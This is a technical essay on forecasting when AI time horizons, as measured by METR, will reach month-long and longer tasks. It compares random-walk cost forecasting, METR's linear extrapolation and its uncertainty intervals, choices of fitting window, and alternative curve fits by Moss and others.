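The logarithm of the median cost falls in proportion to τ, but the correction contains a τ² term. The correction therefore eventually outgrows this decline, however fast the cost has been falling, and the expected cost rises without limit. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to parameter uncertainty, since the τ² term comes from error in the estimated rate.

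Expected cost can start to rise within a normal planning horizon, even while median cost keeps falling. Suppose a forecaster has only five yearly changes for a technology with the drift and noise of solar panels. Her median cost falls by about 10% every year. Her expected cost falls for 20 years, then starts to rise, and after 39 years it is above today's, because the few cases in which the true trend is upward dominate the average. If she also allows for not knowing K, the heavy tails of the Student t distribution make the expected cost infinite at every horizon.

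Averaging panels per dollar instead of cost per panel would give the opposite impression. The fastest-improving cases would dominate that average, as they did when the forecaster averaged capability over possible growth rates. The median avoids this conflict because the median number of panels per dollar is one divided by the median cost per panel. Farmer and Lafond used the median partly because it doesn't require an estimate of K.

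### From costs to dates

We can use the model to forecast dates by fixing a target cost and calculating the probability that the cost is at or below it in each future year. Transistors, for example, have a drift of −0.50 and noise of 0.24 a year. If the target is a tenfold fall in cost, the distance on the logarithmic scale is ln 10 = 2.303, so reaching it takes 2.303/0.50, or 4.6 years, at the estimated rate.

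After τ years, the expected fall in the logarithm exceeds the distance to the target by 0.50τ − 2.303. Dividing by the scale of the forecast error gives

z = (0.50τ − 2.303) / (0.24 · √(τ + τ²/m))

and the probability is the share of the Student t distribution below z. The full transistor record has 37 yearly changes. The table compares it with a record of only five that happens to give the same drift and noise, leaving out autocorrelation in both cases.

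| Years from now | Chance of being at or below the target, 5 changes | Same, 37 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 33% | 28% |
| 5 | 60% | 63% |
| 6 | 77% | 86% |
| 8 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 98.4% | over 99.99% |
| Limit | 99.5% | over 99.99% |

Both columns reach 50% at 4.6 years because z is zero there for any K and m. So symmetric error in the rate does not change the median date, even when there is also noise.

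With five changes, the probability never exceeds 99.5%, however long the forecaster waits. Over a very long period, the accumulated drift is much larger than both the distance to the target and the noise, which grows only with the square root of time. The outcome then depends on whether the true drift is downward, and with five changes there is a 0.5% chance that it is zero or upward. In the formula, z approaches 0.50 · √m / 0.24 as τ increases. This limit doesn't depend on the target, so the maximum probability is the same for a hundredfold fall as for a tenfold one.

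The ceiling can be much lower for slower or noisier technologies. It is 89% with five changes and the drift and noise of solar panels. Autocorrelation also lowers the ceiling, to just under 99% in the transistor example with θ = 0.63. Because there is always some probability that the cost never settles below the target, the forecast has no finite mean date.

### The first arrival when the rate is known

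A cost can fall below the target one year and rise above it the next. The table gives the chance that the cost is below the target in a particular year, but a forecaster who wants to know when it first falls below the target needs the chance that it has done so at least once by that year. The time until it first does so is called the first-passage time.

Suppose now that the growth rate g is known exactly and only noise remains. If the logarithm moves continuously, with independent shocks, the first-passage time over a distance L follows the inverse Gaussian distribution. *Inverse Gaussian Distribution, Introduction and Applications* (2025) gives its density, which in the notation used here is

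f(t) = L / (K√(2πt³)) · exp(−(L − gt)² / (2K²t))

Buchen, Partington and colleagues (2017), in *Returns and Doubling Times*, derived the mean and variance for the time an investment takes to double. For a general distance L they are

mean = L/g and variance = L · K²/g³

The formula for the mean doesn't contain K, so adding noise doesn't change the mean arrival time. On arrival, the logarithm has covered the distance L. The shocks average out to zero, so on average the drift accounts for all of that distance, which takes L/g years.

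The median, however, gets earlier. In the transistor example, the chance that the cost is below the target after 4.6 years is exactly 50%. In some of the cases where the cost is above the target at that point, it had fallen below earlier and risen again, so the chance that it has reached the target at least once by then is more than 50%. The median first arrival is at 4.49 years, about six weeks before the mean. When noise is small relative to drift, the median is earlier than the mean by about K²/(2g²) years, whatever the distance to the target.

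The gap between the mean and the median is larger for noisier technologies. For DNA sequencing, with a yearly improvement of 0.84 and noise of 0.83, the mean time to a tenfold fall in cost is 33 months and the median is 28. Stock prices are even noisier relative to their growth. Buchen and colleagues repeatedly resampled daily returns on a broad US share index from 1988 to 2013 and found that the index took 7.4 years on average to double, with a standard deviation of 5 years. An inverse Gaussian distribution with those values has a median of about 6 years.

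The same data show why a forecaster shouldn't estimate a typical doubling time by averaging the doubling times of individual periods. For the share index, this gives 0.4 years from daily returns and minus 1.9 years from monthly returns, because periods with almost no growth have very large positive or negative doubling times. Averaging the growth rates and then converting the result to a doubling time gives 7.3 years in both cases.

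As with an unknown rate, the direction of the effect depends on what the forecaster keeps fixed. Noise leaves the mean time to reach the target unchanged only if she fixes g, the average growth rate of the logarithm of capability. If she instead fixes the growth rate of expected capability, which equals g + K²/2, more noise means a lower g and a longer mean time. For example, if expected capability grows at 0.50 a year and the noise K is 0.24, g is 0.47, and the mean time to a tenfold improvement is 59 months, compared with 55 months without noise.

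The variance formula also gives the standard deviation of the date as K/g times the square root of the mean arrival time. In Farmer and Lafond's data, K was roughly 0.76 times the rate of improvement, so noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.5 years for a date 4 years away and 3 years for a date 16 years away. A fast technology reaches a given target sooner, but its date has a larger proportional error because there is less time for good and bad years to cancel out.

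If the drift is also unknown, the first-passage probability can level off below 100% too. As *On the successive passage times of certain one-dimensional diffusions* (2018) sets out, a random walk of this kind is certain to reach the target eventually if it drifts towards it or has no drift. If it drifts away, it may still reach the target by chance, with probability exp(−2|g|L/K²). For example, a cost that rises by 0.05 a year on the logarithmic scale, with noise of 0.24, has about a 2% chance of ever falling tenfold. The probability of ever reaching the target therefore levels off slightly higher than the probability of staying below it, but still below 100%.

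### How far the results apply to AI

AI forecasters have a much shorter record to work with than transistor forecasters do. METR's time horizons cover dozens of models but only about seven years, starting in 2019. In a random walk, the estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the years between them, because the values in between cancel. Measuring more models within the same seven years therefore gives a better estimate of the noise but does little to improve the estimate of the growth rate, unless the individual measurements are very inaccurate.

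According to the formula, with seven years of data, 58% of the error variance five years ahead comes from noise and 42% from uncertainty about the rate. If AI progress behaved like these technologies, a forecast that allowed only for an unknown constant rate would leave out more than half of the variance five years ahead.

The pattern in these 53 technologies may not hold for AI. The fastest of them, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 a year, while METR's original doubling time of 207 days corresponds to about 1.2. Extending the line relating noise to speed would give AI a yearly noise of about 0.95, but no technology in the data improved fast enough to test the line there. Farmer and Lafond also note that long records of computing show faster-than-exponential growth, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

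Forecasting is also harder when the thing being measured changes over time. Farmer and Lafond treat electricity as a favourable case, since a kilowatt-hour is the same product in every decade. Television sets are a less favourable case because they improved greatly over the period of the record. A time horizon is closer to the television set, because it depends on which tasks the testers include. METR's estimate of the trend changed when it enlarged its set of tasks, and a change in the tasks can be mistaken for a change in the growth rate.

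The choice of technologies probably makes the historical record look more reassuring than it should. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs hadn't fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They judged this from each full record, including the years they then forecast, but someone forecasting at the time couldn't have known which trends would last. Lafond and colleagues say that their own data, which largely overlap with these, came from published studies of experience curves and are likely to have a strong sample bias. Many of the records are for chemicals and come from a book published in 1972. The hindcasts are therefore better evidence of how far a continuing trend strays from its forecast than of how often a promising trend ends.

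## METR's extrapolation to month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of AI time horizons and extended it to find when it would reach one month of human work, which they count as 167 working hours. Forecasters of technology costs have often used the same method. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to become productive after about that long, so an AI that can do month-long tasks might also be able to learn the background knowledge a job requires. Their central estimate was mid-2029. By February 2026, METR was measuring time horizons that their line doesn't reach until 2027.

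### From test results to a date

The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take more than a working day. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as each task's length. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.

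For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length w:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln w)))

METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When w equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on tasks four times as long. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, has a time horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from April 2025, has one of 110 minutes.

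The next step is a least-squares line through the logarithms of the time horizons, plotted against release date t:

ln h = a + gt

The slope g is the growth rate, about 1.22 per year, which gives the doubling time of 207 days. With h in hours, the line reaches the target at

t = (ln 167 − a) / g

At 207 days per doubling, a trend line that reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 was at about one hour in April 2025, when o3 was at 110 minutes. The extrapolation therefore assumes that o3's lead over the line, nearly one doubling, is temporary. A forecaster who used the random walk from the study of 53 technologies would treat the lead as permanent and count from o3's 110 minutes. With the same doubling time, she would predict 167 hours at about the end of 2028, half a year earlier. Kwa and colleagues calculated that o3's lead was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006) and suggested that growth might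 have sped up since 2024.

### The interval around mid-2029

The 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, comes from a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study many times. Kwa and colleagues drew a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, redrew the models' attempts at them, and fit the curves and the line again. They did this 10,000 times.

To estimate the uncertainty in the date, METR examined one source of error at a time and made 10,000 random changes to the data for each. It varied which tasks and models were in the data, which attempts counted, and how the fit weighted the tasks. It also multiplied every task's length by a random factor to imitate errors in the human times. The resulting 80% interval was about two years wide, but the paper gives it as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion. Since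 most of these errors could go either way, they mainly widen the range around mid-2029 without moving the median much.

The interval shows how far the date might have moved if METR had run the same kind of study with different tasks, a much narrower question than when AI will be able to do a month of someone's job. It leaves out future changes in the trend and whether results on these tasks carry over to real work, which Kwa and colleagues consider their main sources of uncertainty. Real tasks rarely come with automatic scoring and often involve other people or changing circumstances.

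Even that narrower interval depends on a correlation between errors. The forecast date is (ln 167 − a)/g, and the errors in a and g are correlated because both estimates come from the same fit. A least-squares line always passes through the point given by the average release date and the average logarithm of the time horizon. If the estimate of g is too high, the line tilts around that point, so it is too high for the latest models and too steep afterwards. Both errors make the forecast date too early.

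If the average release date is mid-2023, the line has 10.6 doublings between then and the target. If the true doubling time is 240 days, each doubling takes 33 days longer and the target date moves to June 2030. If it is 166 days, the date moves to April 2028. A forecaster who took the line's level in April 2025 as exact would apply the same errors to only the 7.4 doublings after that date. Her range would run from September 2028 to March 2030, or 18 months instead of 26. By ignoring the correlation, she would make her forecast look more certain than it is.

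The range of dates can also be lopsided. If the error in g were symmetric, the late side would be longer. METR's interval for the doubling time extends 41 days below the estimate and 33 days above it, which makes the early side slightly longer. With very noisy data, the interval for g could include zero, and the range of dates would then have no upper limit. METR's interval for g is well above zero, at 1.5 to 2.2 doublings a year.

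### Errors in level and errors in rate

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to choose easy ones, every model's time horizon would be too high by a similar factor, and the trend line would move up without changing slope. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's time horizon.

The table compares a tenfold error in level, which is always 3.3 doublings, with an error in the doubling time, which applies to every remaining doubling. Both rows start from a doubling time of 131 days.

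| Error | Delay with 3.8 doublings remaining | Delay with 14.3 doublings remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon is a tenth of the measured value | 14 months | 14 months |
| Doubling time is 197 days instead of 131 | 8 months | 31 months |

The two delays are equal when 6.6 doublings remain. If the target is closer than that, a tenfold error in level can matter more than a large error in the rate.

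Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the level of the time horizon much more than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for failed human attempts, averages of only a few attempts, and tasks that no human completed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so a 10% error in the doubling time would shift the date just as much for a target 12 doublings away. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If METR did, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks relative to the easier ones,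 which would affect the growth rate.

The same arithmetic applies to work that METR's main tasks don't cover. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. METR estimated in its January 2026 note on limitations that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons grew at METR's original rate, AI would do month-long tasks of this kind three to four years after month-long software tasks. If growth were also slower for computer use, the delay would keep increasing for more distant targets.

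### The choice of fitting window

In January 2026, METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR gave three doubling times, each from a fit that starts at a different date.

The next table applies them to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which has a time horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 3.8 doublings. Some forecasts that use METR's trend as an input have far more distant targets, so the table also includes a target of 125 work-years (about 250,000 hours), which takes 14.3 doublings.

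| Models in the fit | Doubling time (days) | Date for 167 hours | Date for 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 | Early 2028 | Late 2033 |
| From 2023 | 130.8 | Mid-2027 | Early 2031 |
| From 2024 | 88.6 | January 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The dates for month-long tasks span 13 months, and those for 125 work-years span more than four years. These ranges are much wider than the bootstrap for any single window would suggest, because the bootstrap resamples tasks but keeps the window fixed.

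If a forecaster gives each window a third of the probability, her median date for 167 hours is mid-2027, the middle of the three dates. If she puts more than half on the full series, her median jumps to early 2028. She has to set the weights by judging whether growth has sped up, because resampling can't determine them.

A longer window averages out more noise: in the random-walk model, a rate estimated from two years of data has 3.5 times the variance of one estimated from seven. But if growth sped up in 2024, a fit to data since 2019 averages the current rate with an older, slower one. Kwa and colleagues noted in 2025 that the trend since 2024 would bring month-long tasks forward to 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in that trend because it was based on only seven frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

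Estimates from short windows have been unstable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. By January 2026, METR's fit to all models since the start of 2024 gave 109 days on the old tasks and 89 days on the new ones.

On the new tasks, the measured time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. This raised the number of doublings between them from 5.7 to 6.5, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different trend.

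Some of the apparent speed-up might also come from measuring AI ability by task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models of early 2024 were in that 2 to 30 minute range, so a trend fitted from that point could overestimate later growth.

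Time horizons kept growing quickly beyond 30 minutes, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, a doubling roughly every 100 days. Two models can't establish a trend, but they make it unlikely that the easy stretch explains the whole speed-up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability. Those measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. The evidence for using a recent window is therefore stronger for METR's kind of task than for work in general.

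The dates in the table combine a time horizon from one version of METR's method with doubling times from another. Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon includes a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026, but the doubling times are from January. METR explained later in March that the original fit penalized steep logistic curves. This made every curve a little too shallow, which raised the estimated time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

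A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which takes one to two months at the rates in the table. The effect on the doubling times also appears to be small. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives later values from METR's results file, with models up to April 2026, of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. These values would make the early-2028 date a month earlier and the mid-2027 date a week earlier.

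### Time horizons near the limit of the tasks

Opus 4.6 was already difficult to measure. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only 5 of them have measured human times, and none is longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% is close to that of the longest tasks. The estimate of that length then depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, and therefore on the model's results on much shorter tasks.

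METR showed that a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. It changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length.

Excluding tasks with public descriptions and solutions cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Errors in the human times probably raise the estimate too, because the tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated. One correction for these errors, applied only to the private tasks, gave 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR warns that it is very uncertain.

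Going from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes 1.2 doublings, which would delay the mid-2027 date by about five months, less than half of the 13-month difference between the shortest and longest fitting windows.

But errors near the upper limit of the tasks can also affect the growth rate, because they change the newest models' time horizons but not the older ones'. Suppose the latest time horizons are twice as high as they should be and those from two years earlier are correct. At 88.6 days per doubling, two years contain 8.2 doublings. Correcting the error removes one of them, which raises the doubling time to about 101 days. The same error matters less over seven years, because correcting it removes one doubling out of 13.

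The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, in March 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its public chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

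### How the 2025 forecast has fared

Progress has so far been faster than forecast. The central forecast, which reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, was about 2.6 hours for February 2026, but Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours. That puts the measured trend 2.2 doublings, or about 15 months, ahead. The central forecast doesn't reach even 8.5 hours, the low end of the interval for Mythos Preview, until January 2027.

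All three dates for 167 hours in the table are earlier than mid-2028, where the original 80% interval begins. The full series has a doubling time close to the original 207 days, but it gives a date more than a year earlier than the original forecast, mostly because it starts from a higher level. That date would move later, towards 2029, if Opus 4.6's lead over the trend line turned out to be temporary.

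Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but also becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Models also designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

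Indirect estimates suggest that models hadn't reached 167 hours by then. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts scores on a general capability index into time horizons on METR's scale. Its comparison with data from OpenAI implies a time horizon of about 9 hours at an 80% success rate. In METR's original data, time horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter than at 50%, so the equivalent at 50% is roughly 35 to 53 hours. Starting from Opus 4.6, the three doubling times in the table would have given about 33, 55 and 114 hours by late November. The estimate fits the two slower trends better than the fastest one, although both steps of the conversion are rough.

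There is also evidence of the kind of trend change that the 2025 interval left out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but with great uncertainty. It also cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine the case properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

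Naam's main objection concerns real work. He estimates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than the METR-based estimates, or only 5.0 and 5.4 doublings. If real-world time horizons grew as fast as METR's, at 131 days per doubling, they would reach the same level about two years later. Naam argues that they grow more slowly, citing OpenAI's results at 80% success between June and October 2026.

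Results for longer tasks look different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. Fitting METR's logistic curve to these four numbers suggests roughly two doublings in seven months, about as fast as METR's trend since 2024. The mix of tasks that researchers gave to agents may have changed, and agents could well improve on long tasks at a 50% success rate while progressing slowly towards 80%. For work that an AI has to get right most of the time, the delay could be much longer than two years.

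## Four curves fitted to the same METR data

METR's dates for month-long tasks all come from straight lines fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon. Changing the fitting window changes the line's slope, but the line stays straight. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Moss (2026) fitted a straight line and three curves to the results from Time Horizon 1.1. All four matched the data about equally well, but for a target of 125 years of human work, the straight line gives a mean date of July 2032 and one of the curves gives December 2029.

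### Tasks as exam questions

Moss used item response theory, a standard tool for scoring exams since the 1960s. A raw exam score depends on how hard the questions happened to be, so an item response model estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(A − B)))

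This is METR's logistic curve with the AI's ability A replacing the logarithm of its time horizon, and the task's difficulty B replacing the logarithm of the task's length. The number c measures how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones.

Ability has no natural unit, so Moss ties difficulty to the time w that a human needs:

B = b₀ + b₁ · ln w + r

The last term, r, is a random amount for each task, because two tasks that take people an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. METR's own method has no such term. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

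An AI's time horizon h is the task length at which average difficulty equals the AI's ability A, so ln h = (A − b₀)/b₁. If ability rises by the same amount each year, the time horizon grows exponentially. Moss modeled ability as a trend over release dates plus a random amount for each AI, since models released on the same day are not equally capable.

### From doubling times to dates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. With the straight-line trend, Moss's posterior for the doubling time has a median of 4.3 months and a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months.

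A computer represents the posterior with thousands of random draws. Each draw is a complete set of values for the model, including one slope and one starting level, so it gives one date for any target. The dates from all the draws form the posterior for the arrival date. Because each draw keeps its slope and level together, the dates reflect the correlation between the errors in the two.

The growth rate has an interval of 2.4 to 3.2 doublings per year around a median of 2.8. This error is symmetric, even though the interval for the doubling time looks lopsided, so it has almost no effect on the median date. The error is also small, with a log spread of about 0.08 compared with 0.5 in the earlier examples, and the mean and median dates are less than a month apart.

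This uncertainty about the rate accounts for nearly all of the range in Moss's straight-line dates. The average release date in his data is September 2024, and his mean date for one-month tasks is 48 months later, or about 11 doublings. Since the interval for the doubling time is 1.4 months wide, the interval for the date should be about 15 months wide, and Moss reports 14. For 125-year tasks, which are 22 doublings after the average release date, the same calculation gives a width of about 30 months, and he reports 28.

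### Four trends, similar fits

The straight line, which Moss calls the linear trend, has a constant doubling time. The quadratic trend adds a term in the square of time, so growth is superexponential. The power-law trend raises time to an exponent estimated from the data. Growth could slow down or speed up under this trend, but speeding up fitted the data better. The saturating trend is an S-curve in ability, which puts a ceiling on the time horizon.

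To compare them, Moss estimated how well each model would predict results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale, which he considered too little to choose between them. Another measure, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual result, was nearly identical for all four. The dates were not:

| Trend | One month: mean date | One month: 95% interval | 125 years: mean date | 125 years: 95% interval |
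|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power-law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never | – |

The linear dates are later than those from METR's fit to models since 2023, although the doubling time is the same. Part of the reason seems to be that Moss measures a month in calendar time, while METR uses 167 working hours. Moss puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 21.1 minutes for an 80% success rate, and his linear trend reaches one month at that success rate 48 months later. Multiplying 21.1 minutes by the growth over those 48 months gives about 800 hours, which is close to the 730 hours in a calendar month. In working time, his linear dates would be about nine months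 earlier. The gap between the linear and quadratic dates and the width of the linear interval would each shrink by a few months.

### How much a constant rate leaves out

For one-month tasks, the linear fit's interval is 14 months wide, and the quadratic fit's mean date is 10 months earlier than the linear fit's. For 125-year tasks, the interval is 28 months wide, but the gap between the means is 31 months. Uncertainty about a constant rate widens the interval in proportion to the distance extrapolated, while the gap between a line and a curve that bends away from it grows faster.

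A forecaster who was sure of the linear trend would put the chance of arrival before June 2031 at only 2.5%, while one who was sure of the quadratic trend would put it at more than 90%. If she gave each trend a 50% probability, the standard deviation of her arrival date would be about 18 months, compared with 7 months for the linear trend alone. The variance under the linear trend, which assumes a constant growth rate, is therefore only about 15% of her total variance.

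METR's measurements are too imprecise to settle soon which curve is right. In January 2026, METR estimated that the error in a single model's time horizon is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. Curves that differ by less than one doubling over the period the data cover are therefore hard to tell apart, even if they differ by many doublings a few years later.

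Moss assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why that should hold for tasks longer than the 30 hours METR has tested. If tasks lasting several weeks are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks lasting one week, time horizons will rise quickly through that range even if ability grows steadily. If difficulty rises steeply there, steady progress will look like a plateau.

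### The median of a mixture

The mean date of a mixture of trends is the weighted average of their mean dates, but the median is the date by which their weighted chances of having reached the target add up to 50%. The next table shows the approximate median date of reaching the 125-year target under different weights. I calculated these dates using skewed distributions matched to Moss's means and intervals, and assumed that the saturating trend never reaches the target.

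| Linear | Quadratic | Power-law | Saturating | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | July 2032 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | January 2032 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | August 2031 |
| 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 | October 2030 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 20% | September 2032 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 40% | February 2033 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 55% | None |
| One third | One third | One third | 0 | October 2030 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | November 2031 |

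Uncertainty about the shape of the curve can therefore move the median date in either direction. Compared with using the linear trend alone, giving some weight to the quadratic makes the median earlier, and giving some weight to the saturating trend makes it later.

The median can be very sensitive to the weights. With only the linear and quadratic trends, raising the weight on the quadratic from 40% to 60% makes the median 15 months earlier. Most of the quadratic dates fall before mid-2031 and most of the linear dates fall after it, with little probability around mid-2031 itself, so a small change in the weights moves the median from one group of dates to the other. In this case, it is better to report both groups than to rely on the median alone.

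A saturating trend has a different effect because it adds probability that the target is never reached. With a weight of 20%, it delays the linear median by only two months, because the linear trend's dates are close together and a slightly later date is enough to bring the total probability to 50%. Adding it to the other three trends with equal weight delays the median by 13 months, because their dates are much more spread out. If the saturating trend has more than half of the weight, there is no median date, and if it has any weight at all, there is no mean date. Moss's dates for the other three trends assume that growth doesn't level off.

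### Human times and older models

Moss warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treats the human time for each task as known. METR often has only two or three successful human attempts to average. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, recalled hearing that for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

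Korenblit, a data science student, later extended the model to allow for errors in the human times. Assuming larger errors in the estimated times changed little, though nobody appears to have reviewed this work. ErnestScribbler's earlier reanalysis also found that such errors mainly affect the level of the time horizon. Moss's intervals may have another weakness, because the model may treat repeated attempts by the same AI at the same task as more informative than they are. Nguyen and Fithian found that such attempts gave the same result in 83% of cases, while a model that treats attempts as independent predicts about 60%. Differences in task difficulty, which Moss includes, explain some of this gap, but Nguyen and Fithian also had to add a correlation between attempts.

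Thomas Kwa of METR pointed out that Moss had left out the older models. He expected data going back to 2019 to favour the linear trend and a power law that bends only slightly upward. When Moss refitted the trends to all the data, their scores differed by even less, about 3 points, and none of the smooth curves followed a visible bend around 2024 very well. Moss doubts that such old models are much use for predicting future growth. Korenblit fitted two straight lines with a break between them, and the break fell in early 2024. His weighting method gave the broken line 64% and the single line 36%, which he called "a lean, not a clear win".

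### Dates for 80% success

There was more disagreement about the 80% time horizon. Moss defines it in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a task picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because an easy task can raise the chance of success at most 20 percentage points above 80%, while a hard one can lower it by as much as 80. Moss considers the marginal horizon more useful in practice. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimates a typical horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published 15 minutes.

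METR replied that its method is closer to the marginal definition. It fits each curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, hard and easy, so differences in difficulty already make the curve shallower. For the latest model in Moss's original data, METR estimated 42 minutes, while Moss estimated about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 for the marginal one. Moss withdrew his claim that METR measures the typical horizon but didn't accept that it measures the marginal one.

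Barry agreed with the marginal definition, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for the best models. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. METR (2026) suggested in its March note on modelling assumptions that its 80% horizons should perhaps rise by about 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% increase was hard to rule out.

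The choice between typical and marginal horizons affects the dates less than it affects the horizons themselves. On the linear trend, using the marginal horizon instead of the typical one delays both targets by 20 months, the time 4.7 doublings take. On the quadratic trend, it delays the one-month target by 11 months and the 125-year target by 10 months, because each doubling takes less time. Even if Moss's marginal horizons are far too short, correcting them would shift the 125-year dates by less than the 31 months between the linear and quadratic trends.

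### The case for a sigmoid

Moss's saturating trend had little influence on the discussion of his post, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made levelling off their main hypothesis in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve, to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The estimated inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

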